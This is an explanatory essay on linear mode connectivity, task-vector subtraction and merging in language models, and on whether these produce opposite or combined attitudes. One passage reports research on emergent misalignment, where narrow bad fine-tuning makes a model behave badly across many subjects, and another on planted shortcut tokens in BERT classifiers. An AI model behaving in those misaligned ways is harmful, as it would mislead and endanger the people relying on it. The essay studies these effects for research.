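### Same data, different rules

Juneja and colleagues compared copies of BERT, an early language model, trained from the same starting weights on the same data. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifying layer on top.

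In one task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well by answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words, but this shortcut fails on pairs such as "the dog scared the cat" and "the dog was scared by the cat". Copies that performed similarly on ordinary sentences could differ widely on HANS, a diagnostic set of such pairs.

Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst models on these traps and interpolated between pairs of them. Loss stayed low along paths between two good models or two bad ones. Paths from a good model to a bad one tended to cross a barrier, even though they measured loss on ordinary test sentences and not on the traps.

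They grouped the full set of models by the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of a path. It catches humps that the ordinary barrier misses. If the losses along a path are 2.0, 1.6, 1.9, 1.6 and 2.0, no point is worse than the ends, but the third is 0.3 worse than the points on either side. The grouping produced two clusters. Models in the larger one used the grammatical structure of a sentence, while those in the smaller one treated it as an unordered bag of words. A second task, recognising duplicate questions, also produced clusters that matched different ways of generalising. On that task, further training moved some models from the edge of the weaker cluster into the stronger one, but it entrenched those near the weaker cluster's centre.

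The match between clusters and rules is good but imperfect. The clusters also differed in their performance on ordinary sentences, so the barriers may partly separate better models from worse ones. Within the weaker cluster, the loss on the traps improved markedly towards the middle of the path between two models that both failed on them, although accuracy did not consistently improve. So even without a barrier, a midpoint can differ from both ends on something the training loss doesn't measure.

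In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) controlled which rule each network learned. They added a small coloured box to photographs, and its position gave away the correct label. A network trained on photographs with boxes learned to rely on the box, while one trained on photographs without boxes learned to rely on the picture. Both had low loss on the photographs with boxes, but the straight path between them crossed a barrier of higher loss. Reordering the neurons to match the networks more closely didn't remove the barrier, although a curved path of low loss did connect them.

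Lubana and colleagues conjecture from such results that if no straight low-loss path connects two networks, the networks must rely on different mechanisms. This implies that networks with the same mechanisms have such a path between them, but networks with different mechanisms could have one too, and Lubana and colleagues say that some may. Their experiments mostly fit the claim that smoothness holds *only* between similar models, but that claim goes further than their conjecture.

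Their fine-tuning experiments raise a more serious problem for inferring attitudes from smooth curves. They first trained a network on photographs of which 60 per cent had the box, then fine-tuned it at a moderate learning rate on 2,500 photographs without boxes. When they kept the box but swapped the picture, the network still gave the answer the box indicated 83 per cent of the time. A different training method, designed partly to push the network across a barrier, cut this to 9 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing among ten labels. Accuracy on clean photographs was similar for the two methods, at 76 and 74 per cent. Across these experiments, networks fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates generally stayed linearly connected to the original and kept its mechanism. Gentle fine-tuning may likewise give smooth attitude curves because it barely changes how the model works.

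### Barriers between large language models

BERT classifiers and image networks are small, and classification is a narrow task. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) still cites both studies as evidence that linear connectivity can fail, and adds theoretical cases. But newer work on language models weakens the case for a link between barriers and mechanisms.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, interpolated between language models that had no common starting point. For two versions of Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, the barrier (the rise in loss along the path between them) was 4.60. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, perplexity at the worst point was about 100 times its typical value at the ends. Models near that point predict text too poorly for their attitudes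 to be worth measuring.

Much of that barrier came from the way the two models arranged their weights. Reordering a network's hidden units, and their connecting weights to match, does not change what it computes. Transformers also allow certain rotations and rescalings that leave the output unchanged. Li and Shen searched for the equivalent forms of both models that gave the lowest loss along the path between them, and the barrier fell to 0.23 without any change in either model's behaviour. A large raw barrier between separately trained models is therefore poor evidence that they work differently. But the method left a significantly higher barrier for the larger OLMo-7B, which could reflect a real difference between the models or a failure to find the best equivalent forms.

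Differences in neuron order probably don't explain Juneja and colleagues' clusters. They tried to match neurons within each attention head and found the models already aligned, as expected of copies from a single checkpoint.

Accuracy can drop sharply between two LoRA adapters even when they share a base model. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Come Together, But Not Right Now*, trained two adapters on the same commonsense questions from different random seeds. At the midpoint between them, accuracy was 39 per cent, compared with around 80 per cent for ordinary adapters on these tests and about 35 per cent for guessing. Their own method, CoTo, switches adapters off in randomly chosen layers during the first three quarters of training. Two adapters trained this way scored 79 per cent at the midpoint. Accuracy between adapters that do roughly the same job can therefore fall almost to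 chance or barely change, depending on how they were trained.

Some of the drop to 39 per cent is likely to be an artefact of how the adapters were averaged, so it does not establish that ordinary adapters learn the task by incompatible mechanisms. Zhuang and colleagues' merging formula averages the A and B factors separately, and they probably did the same here. As the earlier example of flipped signs showed, performance can collapse along such a path even between two adapters with identical updates. In the paper's tests of merging adapters trained on different language tasks, averaging the factors gave Llama-2-13B a mean accuracy of 50 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for averaging the full updates. Accuracy may therefore be much flatter along the true straight path, which averages the full updates.

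### The same answer for different reasons

Suppose one model learned a free-market outlook from essays, and another learned to agree with whatever the user proposes. Both agree with a one-line survey item saying that taxes should be lower. If the sceptical view is right, the model halfway between them in weight space may not agree at all.

A toy calculation shows how. Suppose each reason works in two steps, with an early layer that recognises something and a later layer that acts on it, and that the effect is the product of the two strengths. In the free-market model, both strengths are 1 for its own route and 0 for the other model's route. In the agreeable model it is the other way round. At a point α along the path, the free-market route has strength (1 − α)² and the agreeable route α². If the original model's log-odds of agreeing are −3 and a route at full strength adds 6, then

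log-odds = −3 + 6[(1 − α)² + α²]

The log-odds of agreeing are 3 for each of the two models, so each agrees 95 per cent of the time. For their average, the log-odds are 0, so it agrees half the time. If each route had three steps, the squares would become cubes and the average would agree only 18 per cent of the time. If both models used the same route, agreement would stay at 95 per cent all the way from one model to the other.

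The same calculation exposes a weakness in the usual experiments, which interpolate between opposite attitudes. Let one route produce a positive attitude and an unrelated route a negative one. The score is then proportional to

α² − (1 − α)² = 2α − 1

which is a straight line. Each route has lost three quarters of its strength at the midpoint, but the losses cancel and the score sits neatly in the middle. A smooth curve from negative to positive sentiment is just what we'd see if the two models shared a mechanism, and also what we'd see if they had nothing in common.

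*Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) comes closest to testing the prediction. They fine-tuned copies of BERT to classify film reviews and planted shortcuts in part of the training data, such as a special token that gave away the label. Each model learned its shortcut almost perfectly. When they averaged the weights of two models with different shortcuts, the resulting model stayed accurate on real reviews but largely lost both shortcuts. A shortcut that both models had learned weakened only slightly. Zaman and colleagues attributed this difference to the models generally using similar weights for knowledge they shared and different weights for knowledge they didn't.

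It isn't very surprising that an unshared shortcut disappears at the midpoint, since only half of the change that produced it remains there. A more telling result comes from two models that passed the same test using different rules. One used the special token wherever it appeared, and the other used it only alongside a second token. Both scored perfectly on reviews that contained both tokens, but accuracy on those reviews dipped in the interpolated models between them, as one rule replaced the other. The dip seems to have been modest, because Zaman and colleagues also remark that interpolation appears to make little difference on this test.

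They also found that averaging models with different social biases, such as a gender bias in one and an age bias in another, reduced bias by up to 68 per cent without harming task performance. These biases were in classification rather than stated opinions, but the result suggests that an attitude found in only one model may fade in a merge while the skills common to both remain.

### What a common start protects against

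Defenders of smooth directions can reply that attitude experiments rarely meet the conditions that produce barriers. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths typically appear when models share the early part of their training or have had their weights aligned. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats a classic demonstration with image networks. It trains one network for a while, splits it into two copies and trains each with different randomness. The later the split, the lower the loss on the path between the finished copies, and the shared period can be a small part of training. Two attitude models share all of pretraining and then usually train separately for a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

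Zhuang and colleagues found that, at their lowest learning rate, adapters that started from nearly identical factors finished only 0.05 apart, although a typical adapter moved about 0.48 during training. At twenty times that learning rate, they finished 1.71 apart. These adapters recognised textures in images, but a common start probably keeps language models close together too, much more so when the learning rate is low. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also matter. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) shows that in narrow networks, two optimizers can reach equally good solutions with a barrier between them.

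The toy calculation also changes if pretraining has already built the first step of each route. Fine-tuning then has to set only the second step, so the two strengths are 1 − α and α, which always add up to 1. Agreement stays at 95 per cent even though the two models reach it by different routes. Sun and colleagues infer that the original Llama could already represent the personality traits, which is some evidence that pretraining builds the first step.

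There is some direct evidence against unrelated two-step routes for sentiment. Rofin and colleagues started from the original GPT-2, added the positive task vector and subtracted the negative one. On the toy account, the score should not move, because subtraction makes both strengths of the negative route −α. Their product is still α², so the negative route cancels the positive one. In fact, sentiment rose by about as much as it did between the two trained models.

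But starting from the same checkpoint doesn't guarantee smoothness. Juneja and colleagues' classifiers all came from one BERT checkpoint and still fell into separate clusters, and Zaman and colleagues' models also shared a checkpoint. One difference is the learning rate, which in Zaman and colleagues' work was twenty times that of the GPT-2 sentiment models and at least four times that of the personality vectors. Another is that a classifier starts with an untrained output layer, whereas a text generator keeps the one it has. The output layer can't fully explain the clusters, though, because models with different output layers connected well within a cluster.

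A decisive experiment would train two copies of a model to the same attitude by different routes, confirm with other questions that the attitude rests on different reasons in each copy, and then score models interpolated between the two. It would also need pairs trained by the same route with different seeds, to show how much the score drops when only the seed differs. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test.

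The closest evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly on many unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses earlier work which found that models trained on different narrow datasets converge on nearly the same direction in their internal activity. If different datasets lead to the same mechanism, averaging two such models' weights should preserve the bad behaviour. But those models were all low-rank fine-tunes of one released checkpoint, and a shared direction in activity is only indirect evidence about the effect of averaging weights.

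*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset to try to reach a different solution. It found no strong run that learned the data equally well but stayed better aligned in general. This null result comes from a limited search, though it fits the idea that gentle fine-tuning from one model can reach few solutions. Separately pretrained models that share an opinion would be a harder test. A researcher would have to align their weights first, as Li and Shen did, before the opinion's absence at the midpoint could count as evidence that the models hold it for different reasons.

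## Does subtracting a change produce the opposite attitude?

In practice, subtracting a task vector usually weakens whatever the training taught and only sometimes produces its opposite, even though α = −1 lies exactly as far from the original model as α = 1 does, in the opposite direction. If subtraction reliably reversed attitudes, a researcher could train a model to be rude, subtract the resulting task vector from the original model, and get a polite model without collecting polite text or doing a second fine-tuning run.

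### Less toxic is not the same as kind

Ilharco and colleagues introduced negation in 2022 as a way to make models forget. When they subtracted image-recognition vectors from a CLIP model, its average accuracy on the eight target tasks fell from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.5 to 72.9. The model lost skills such as reading house numbers, which have no opposite for it to gain.

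They also tested the method on toxicity. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments from the Civil Comments dataset with toxicity scores above 0.8, then subtracted the vector and compared the resulting model with several controls.

| Model | Toxic texts, % | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
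| Random vector of the same size | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0 | over 10 billion |

The random vector changed nothing, so the direction of the step matters and not only its length. Subtraction reduced toxicity more than training directly on harmless comments did. Low toxicity alone doesn't show that a method worked. Gradient ascent, in the last row, trains a model to predict toxic comments as badly as possible. None of the resulting model's texts counted as toxic, but it could no longer predict ordinary English.

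Adding the vector raised the rate by 52 percentage points and subtracting it lowered the rate by 4, which looks hopelessly lopsided. But the rate had only 4.8 points left to fall. Log-odds have no floor, and on that scale the original model is at −3.0, the toxic one at 0.3 and the subtracted one at −4.8. Subtraction therefore moved the model a little over half as far as addition did. (This is only a rough comparison, because Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient on held-out data and it may not have been exactly −1.)

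Even a perfectly symmetrical result wouldn't show that the model had acquired an opposite attitude, because the toxicity scale runs only from toxic to non-toxic. A weather report and a heartfelt compliment should both score at the bottom, and 95 per cent of the original model's texts were already on the harmless side. After subtraction, the model might have become kinder or merely blander, and a toxicity classifier can't distinguish the two. Detecting an opposite attitude requires a scale that runs from one attitude through neutral to its opposite.

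### A scale with room on both sides

*Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (Dige, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measures stereotyping on such a scale. It uses CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. An unbiased model scores 0.5, and a model with thoroughly reversed prejudices would score close to 0.

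Researchers trained LoRA adapters on 14,872 biased sentences and subtracted them from Llama 2 7B and three sizes of OPT, an older family of open models. They scaled the subtraction by a coefficient from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2. Bias fell consistently in all four models as the coefficient rose. Llama's bias score fell fastest at the start, while the OPT scores fell slowly at first and then more steeply.

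At a coefficient of 0.6, which Dige and colleagues preferred, Llama's score fell from 0.667 to 0.588 with little other loss. At full strength, the four models' scores were 12 to 18 per cent lower than at the start. Llama's fell the most, to about 0.55, which is still on the stereotyped side of neutral. An equal bias in the opposite direction would be a score of 0.333. If the score kept falling at the same average rate, Llama would need almost three full subtractions to reach it. One full subtraction had already reduced its accuracy on trivia questions from 62 to 57 per cent and on commonsense reasoning from 59 to 52. The model also drifted off the subject and became incoherent when asked to continue a passage about Sikhs.

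Averages can hide reversals in particular categories. The smallest OPT model's nationality score fell from 0.602 to 0.486 at a coefficient of 0.6. That is just past neutral, but too close to neutral to count as an opposite prejudice. The middle-sized OPT model became slightly more biased on disability, where its score rose from 0.723 to 0.754.

One likely reason for the partial effect is that the training text contained much besides stereotypes. More than 70 per cent of the sentences came from Civil Comments, from which Dige and colleagues had selected sentences that attacked people's identity or were sexually explicit. Subtracting the adapter presumably also removed some general abusiveness and some habits of online commenters.

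### What else the vector removes

In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) tried to subtract only the relevant part of a task vector. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on toxic text and compared the resulting vectors with those of seven other fine-tuned versions of the model, trained on data such as physics books, Roman history and general instructions. Anything a toxicity vector shares with a physics vector is unlikely to concern toxicity.

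Damirchi and colleagues' method works on one weight matrix at a time. Each task vector's change to the matrix can push the layer's output only in certain directions, which together form a subspace. The method projects onto one vector's subspace and then onto another's, and only a direction that belongs to both keeps its full length. Since fine-tuning never produces perfect overlaps, they counted a direction as shared if it kept at least 85 per cent of its length, which for two subspaces means that they come within about 23 degrees of each other. They deleted the shared directions from the toxicity vector and subtracted the rest.

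| Llama 2 7B | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Average on four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |

Damirchi and colleagues conclude that plain task vectors fail to reduce toxicity effectively because of their shared component. Their results on ToxiGen, a benchmark of subtle hate speech, fit that conclusion, but plain subtraction still removed two thirds of the toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, which uses sentence openings likely to provoke toxic continuations. Its more consistent fault is that it damages other abilities. It lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 39.0 to 30.1, while subtracting only the unique part lowered it to 36.3 or 37.8. The comparison may not be perfectly fair, because Damirchi and colleagues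 took the baseline results from an earlier paper on a rival method, and the training in that paper may have differed.

They also varied the number of other models used to identify the shared component. With only two vectors in the comparison, the model's abilities declined most as the coefficient grew. The decline was slower when more vectors were included. This is what we'd expect if each added vector helped identify more of what the toxicity vector shared with ordinary fine-tuning.

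### Ten subtracted personalities

Personality is a better test than toxicity because each Big Five trait has two recognised poles. Sun and colleagues separately subtracted each of their ten personality vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at α = −1. If the vectors were true directions, subtracting the high-extraversion vector would make the model more introverted, and subtracting the low-extraversion vector would make it more extraverted.

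Splitting the response into two parts makes the results easier to read. Let f(α) be the trait score. The odd part

o = [f(1) − f(−1)] / 2

measures how far the score reverses when the vector does. The even part

e = [f(1) + f(−1) − 2f(0)] / 2

measures any change that is the same in both directions. Adding the vector changes the score by e + o, and subtracting it changes the score by e − o. In terms of the earlier Taylor expansion, the odd part is the slope b plus higher odd-order terms, and the even part is half the curvature k plus higher even-order terms. Exact mirroring requires an even part of zero, and the weaker kind of reversal only requires the odd part to be larger than the even part in absolute value.

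The table applies this split to the scores that Sun and colleagues report.

| Trait and original score | Vector | Added | Subtracted | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, 4.24 | high | 5.00 | 2.28 | 1.36 | −0.60 |
| | low | 2.06 | 3.44 | −0.69 | −1.49 |
| Conscientiousness, 3.65 | high | 4.89 | 2.76 | 1.07 | 0.18 |
| | low | 2.02 | 3.22 | −0.60 | −1.03 |
| Extraversion, 2.80 | high | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.57 | 0.12 |
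| | low | 1.95 | 2.75 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Agreeableness, 4.24 | high | 4.69 | 2.60 | 1.05 | −0.60 |
| | low | 1.33 | 3.60 | −1.14 | −1.78 |
| Neuroticism, 2.57 | high | 4.38 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 0.27 |
| | low | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.23 | −0.60 |

Subtracting each high-trait vector had the opposite effect to adding it. For high extraversion, the two effects were nearly equal in size over this range, as adding the vector raised the score by 1.68 points and subtracting it lowered the score by 1.45. The effects were less symmetric for openness and agreeableness, possibly because of the questionnaire, since the original model already scored 4.24 out of 5 on both and had little room to rise.

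Subtracting a low-trait vector should raise the trait's score, but in Sun and colleagues' table all five scores end up below the original model's. In the September 2025 preprint of the paper, they nevertheless write that subtraction increased the scores, and they take this as confirmation that the vectors encode direction along the trait. The fall for extraversion, from 2.80 to 2.75, is small enough to be noise, but agreeableness falls by 0.64 points and neuroticism by 0.82. Subtracting the low-neuroticism vector even made the model less neurotic than adding it did.

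A ceiling effect can't explain these results, because a ceiling only stops a score from rising and these scores fell below their starting points. The neuroticism score also had room to rise by 2.43 points.

The subtracted models still differ in the expected direction when compared with each other instead of with the original. For every trait, subtracting the low vector gives a higher score than subtracting the high vector, by between 0.45 points (neuroticism) and 1.40 points (extraversion). However, something else lowers both models' scores, since their average is below the original score on every trait, by between 0.66 and 1.38 points.

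Sun and colleagues noticed a likely cause in the models' answers, which included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". All ten vectors came from training on human-like dialogues, which probably taught the model to talk like a person with a temperament. Subtracting any of them removes some of that habit. A model that denies having an inner life will score low on neuroticism, and probably on extraversion too, whichever vector was subtracted. If the scorer had treated such answers as neutral, the scores would have drifted towards 3, the middle of the scale. Extraversion and neuroticism began below 3 and fell further, so neutral scoring can't fully explain the drop.

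### The geometry of opposites

The damage that subtraction does can be described with two vectors. Write the high-trait and low-trait task vectors as

h = s + d and l = s − d

where s is the shared component and d is the part in which they differ. Both can be computed from the trained models: s is half the sum of the two vectors, and d is half their difference. If h and l have the same length, s and d are automatically perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle between the two task vectors is

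cos(h, l) = (|s|² − |d|²) / (|s|² + |d|²)

A cosine of −1 means the vectors are exact opposites, with no shared component. A cosine of 0 means s and d are equally long, and a positive cosine means s is longer than d.

Subtracting the low vector moves the model by −l = d − s. This includes the wanted step d, but also takes away the shared component, which the high-trait model gained. Whether the subtracted model ends up any nearer to the high-trait model depends on the cosine. The squared distance between them is

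|h + l|² = 2|h|²(1 + cos(h, l))

Sun and colleagues report cosines above 0.3 among their ten vectors. This is a lot of overlap, because unrelated vectors with eight billion entries would have a cosine very close to zero. At a cosine of 0.3, the component shared by the high and low vectors accounts for 65 per cent of each one's squared length. Subtracting the low vector was meant to move the original model towards high extraversion, but in weight space it increases the distance to the high-extraversion model from one vector length to 1.6.

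This explains why subtracting the low vector is different from adding the high one, but it doesn't alone explain the even parts in the table. If the score were a linear function of the weights, the even part would be zero however large s was. If adding and subtracting the same vector both lower the score, the response must be nonlinear, probably along the shared component. Adding s may make a model chattier without lowering its openness or agreeableness much, while subtracting s from a model that never had such training can damage how it answers questions about itself.

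The effect of d on the trait also seems to depend on how much of the shared component s is present. The two trained extraversion models differ by 2.53 points, while the two models produced by subtraction differ by 1.40, although both pairs are 2d apart in weight space. For conscientiousness, the difference shrinks from 2.87 points to 0.46.

The remedy is the one that worked in the film-review experiment, which is to move along the difference between two opposite vectors. Half of that difference is exactly d:

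½(h − l) = ½[(s + d) − (s − d)] = d

Adding d to the original model should raise the trait and subtracting it should lower it, without using s in either case. When the cosine between the two task vectors is 0.3, d is only 59 per cent as long as either of them, which leaves some room for larger coefficients before the model breaks down.

Sun and colleagues subtracted only single vectors, so they did not test d directly, but their scores allow a guess. If the difference between high and low extraversion shrinks steadily as s goes from fully present to fully subtracted, it should be about 1.97 points when s is absent. Adding d to the original model would then give an extraversion score of about 3.8, below the 4.48 that training achieved, and subtracting d would give about 1.8. Removing the shared component would make the response more symmetrical but weaken the high-extraversion effect, because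 speaking like a person is partly why a model sounds extraverted.

The drawback is that someone who has both h and l has already trained the opposite attitude and doesn't need subtraction to produce it. The difference vector is still useful for measuring intermediate intensities, or for modifying another checkpoint without changing how it converses. An easier approximation would be to train one model on the attitude and a control model on neutral text in the same format, then subtract the control's task vector from the attitude's.

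The same problem would arise in the earlier political example. Subtracting the left-wing vector alone would remove some of the model's essay-writing habit along with some of its left-wing opinions, and a model that has become evasive or incoherent might give more neutral answers to a political questionnaire. A shift from left to centre would therefore be weak evidence of reversal, and it would be much stronger evidence if a model that started at the centre moved right and argued fluently for right-wing positions. No published study appears to report this experiment.

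### Training the poles against each other

The shared component comes from the training recipe, so a different recipe may leave less of it. *Persona Cartography* (Baines and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence for this. It started from the same model as Sun and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and studied the same five traits, but its inverted vectors behaved much more like real opposites than theirs did.

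Baines and colleagues trained ten LoRA adapters, an amplifier and a suppressor for each of five traits, with a modified version of Open Character Training, an existing method of giving a model a chosen character. In the first stage, a larger "teacher" model receives a constitution, which is a short list of first-person statements describing the speaker as, for example, highly extraverted and not varying on the other four traits. The teacher writes pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that fits the constitution and one that doesn't. The smaller model learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. In the second stage, the smaller model writes conversations with itself and reflections on its own character, then trains on both by ordinary imitation.

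Baines and colleagues' main change to the method was to have the teacher write both the preferred and the rejected responses. In earlier versions they tried, the teacher wrote the preferred response and the smaller model supplied the rejected one. They found that the change gave a cleaner direction, reduced correlations between the traits, and helped amplifiers and suppressors move a trait in opposite ways.

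The mathematics of DPO suggests why. At the first training step, the weights move in the direction

∇log p(y⁺) − ∇log p(y⁻)

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part for the trait and a part for everything else, such as the teacher's vocabulary and the usual length of its answers. When the teacher writes both responses, the second part is nearly the same in the two gradients and cancels. Only the trait is left. If the amplifier and the suppressor trained on the same pairs with the preference swapped, their first steps would be exact opposites, and s would be zero.

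When the smaller model writes the rejected response, the subtraction leaves the difference between the teacher's style and the smaller model's. The amplifier and the suppressor both learn to prefer the teacher's writing, so this difference has the same sign in both and becomes a shared component. Sun and colleagues made their vectors by plain imitation of example dialogues. This method subtracts nothing, so everything the dialogues have in common goes into the weights along with the trait.

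The resulting adapters fit this account. For all five traits on the Llama model, the cosine between the amplifier and the suppressor was negative. When Baines and colleagues reduced the ten adapters and the original model to their main axes of variation, each amplifier lay on the opposite side of the original model from its suppressor on the four largest axes. Pipelines that didn't use teacher-written pairs did not show this pattern. By the formula above, a negative cosine means that the difference d is longer than the shared component s, so subtracting a suppressor moves the model at least partly towards the amplifier.

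Baines and colleagues inverted an adapter by multiplying its full weight update by −1. Flipping the sign of both stored factors would have done nothing, because the signs cancel when the factors are multiplied. An inverted amplifier suppressed its trait, and an inverted suppressor amplified it. In the older study, subtracting the low vectors failed to amplify the trait.

Baines and colleagues' clearest demonstration used Gemma-3-27B-IT, a Google model that other researchers had found to express frustration when it couldn't solve a problem. In one conversation, its replies included pleas for the nightmare to stop and a claim that the puzzle was flawed. Baines and colleagues gave it impossible problems over eight turns and had another language model rate its frustration. The trained neuroticism amplifier increased frustration and the trained suppressor reduced it. Inverting either one had an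 effect similar to that of the other.

This is a better test than a toxicity rate because it compares the inverted adapter with a model trained to have the opposite trait, which gives "opposite" a concrete meaning. It also measures how the model behaves in a difficult conversation, not only how it describes itself. But frustration, like toxicity, can't fall below zero, and a model that never gets frustrated isn't necessarily cheerful. The increase in frustration from the inverted suppressor is stronger evidence, because simple damage to the model would be less likely to produce that particular emotion.

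### The part that doesn't cancel

The improved recipe didn't eliminate the shared component. Baines and colleagues also trained a control adapter with a constitution that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. This adapter would have had almost no effect if the recipe taught only the trait, but it noticeably changed the model's behaviour, including its frustration. In another test, where a user wrongly objected to a correct answer, the control adapter changed how often the model apologised almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did.

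Two explanations seem possible. An instruction not to vary on any trait may itself move the model towards a particular personality, such as a carefully moderate one. Or the pipeline may have an effect that doesn't depend on the constitution. The second stage is a plausible source of such an effect, because it trains by imitation and has no rejected response to cancel it out.

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished draft with some experiments unfinished, measures the two stages separately in 134 trait adapters trained with a similar recipe on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. Most of the traits are adjectives that psychologists use as markers of the Big Five, twenty for each factor. The first stage, preference training on contrasting pairs, made opposites point slightly apart. Adapters for adjectives from opposite poles of the same factor had an average cosine of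 −0.08, compared with +0.24 for adjectives from the same pole. In the second-stage adapters, trained by imitation, opposites pointed slightly together, with an average cosine of +0.12.

A single direction common to all 134 second-stage adapters accounted for 15 per cent of their squared length. When the researchers added this direction to the original model, it stopped offering advice, such as a list of possible messages, and began describing its feelings: "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". The share of first-person answers in character rose from zero to 46 per cent. A mixture of the same adapters with balanced positive and negative signs had no such effect, as the half-difference formula predicts. The draft's model and recipe differ from those of Sun and colleagues, but adding its direction seems to have the opposite effect to subtracting their vectors, which produced disclaimers.

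These small cosines are hard to interpret because the cosine between two adapters also depends on their random starting points. In the draft, the researchers also retrained adapters for forty traits on the same data from a different starting point. The average cosine between an adapter and its retrained twin was only 0.018, because a rank-64 adapter can use only a small part of the available space and two random starting points select almost entirely different parts. Yet the cosines among the retrained adapters closely matched those among the originals, with a correlation of 0.997. A cosine near zero between adapters with different starting points is therefore very weak evidence of whether their effects are similar, unrelated or opposite. The comparison is informative only when the adapters share a starting point, and even then the behaviour of the inverted model is better evidence than the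 cosine.

Removing the shared component can also go wrong. In the analysis of the Llama adapters, the smallest axis of variation separated all ten of them from the original model, so it appeared to be a product of the pipeline. Baines and colleagues shifted the adapters along this axis, hoping to improve them, but the adapters lost their traits. The shared component may include the ability to speak in character, which the extraversion and conscientiousness scores suggested a model needs for a trait to come through fully. The smallest axis may also have been a poor estimate of the shared component, in which case the failure reflects the method more than the component's role.

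Even directions built from opposites don't have equal effects both ways. *Do the Dials Turn One Thing*, a page from the same project as the draft, reports that moving backwards behaves worse than moving forwards along axes made by averaging the adapters for a factor's positive adjectives and subtracting the average for its negative ones. Apart from scale, these axes use the half-difference construction, applied to groups of adapters. The draft gives figures for five related directions from a factor analysis of the adapters. A separate model judged the results on scales from 1 to 7.

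| Direction | Change at α = +2 | Change at α = −2 | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.5 | −2.1 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Competence | +0.7 | −3.5 | 2.1 | −1.4 |
| Fearful withdrawal | +0.2 | −1.9 | 1.05 | −0.85 |
| Arousal | +1.5 | −0.6 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Imagination | +1.1 | −2.1 | 1.6 | −0.5 |

All five reverse in the weak sense, unlike the low personality vectors. Warmth comes fairly close to mirroring, while fearful withdrawal barely rises in the positive direction. Some of the imbalance may come from limited room at the top of the scale, since the original model already scored 5.7 out of 7 for conscientiousness and 5.5 for intellect. Some of it looks like general damage, because every move in the suppressing direction lowered both of those scores, whichever trait it targeted.

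Perfect mirroring may be too strict a standard. The researchers also trained separate adapters for the two poles of each factor, and these also had unequal effects. As a share of the room available on the scale, the extraversion amplifier raised its trait by 64 per cent, while the suppressor lowered it by 21 per cent. For emotional stability, the amplifier raised the trait by 10 per cent and the suppressor lowered it by 26 per cent. If direct training can't move a trait equally far in both directions, there is little reason to expect subtraction to do so, and it is fairer to compare an inverted adapter with one trained for the opposite pole.

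## Do several attitudes combine without disturbing one another?

Giving a model a whole character means changing several attitudes at once. Someone might want it to be cheerful, careful and slow to take offence, and might already have a task vector for each trait. The obvious method is to add all three vectors to the original model, but this works only if each vector has the same effect when combined with the others as it has alone.

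Choose one attitude score. Let Δ₁ be its change when a researcher adds the first vector alone, Δ₂ its change with the second alone, and Δ₁₂ its change with both. The effects are additive if

Δ₁₂ = Δ₁ + Δ₂

and the interaction term measures how far this fails:

I = Δ₁₂ − Δ₁ − Δ₂

Suppose a model scores 3.0 for agreeableness, 3.8 with one vector added and 3.4 with only a second vector added. If the effects were additive, the model would score 4.2 with both. If it scores 3.9 instead, the interaction is −0.3. Some interactions come from the scale alone, because two vectors that both raise a score near its maximum can't both have their full effect.

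To second order, the interaction is

I ≈ α₁α₂ τ₁ᵀHτ₂

where H is again the table of second derivatives. The curvature of each vector's own response curve cancels out, because it appears in Δ₁₂ and also in Δ₁ or Δ₂. Two vectors with bent response curves can therefore be perfectly additive, and two with straight ones can interact strongly. If the score were simply the product of the two coefficients, each vector alone would do nothing and both curves would be flat, but the two together would raise the score. So the smooth single-trait curves are no evidence that traits combine.

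The formula also explains why attitudes disturb one another less in weak mixtures than in strong ones. Halving both coefficients halves each separate effect but quarters the interaction. Averaging five vectors gives each a coefficient of one fifth, which cuts each interaction to a twenty-fifth but also cuts each separate effect to a fifth, so every attitude comes out weak.

### Merging four weights by hand

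TIES and DARE, the two methods that alter task vectors before combining them, are easiest to follow on a model with only four weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task vector | 6 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Second task vector | 5 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
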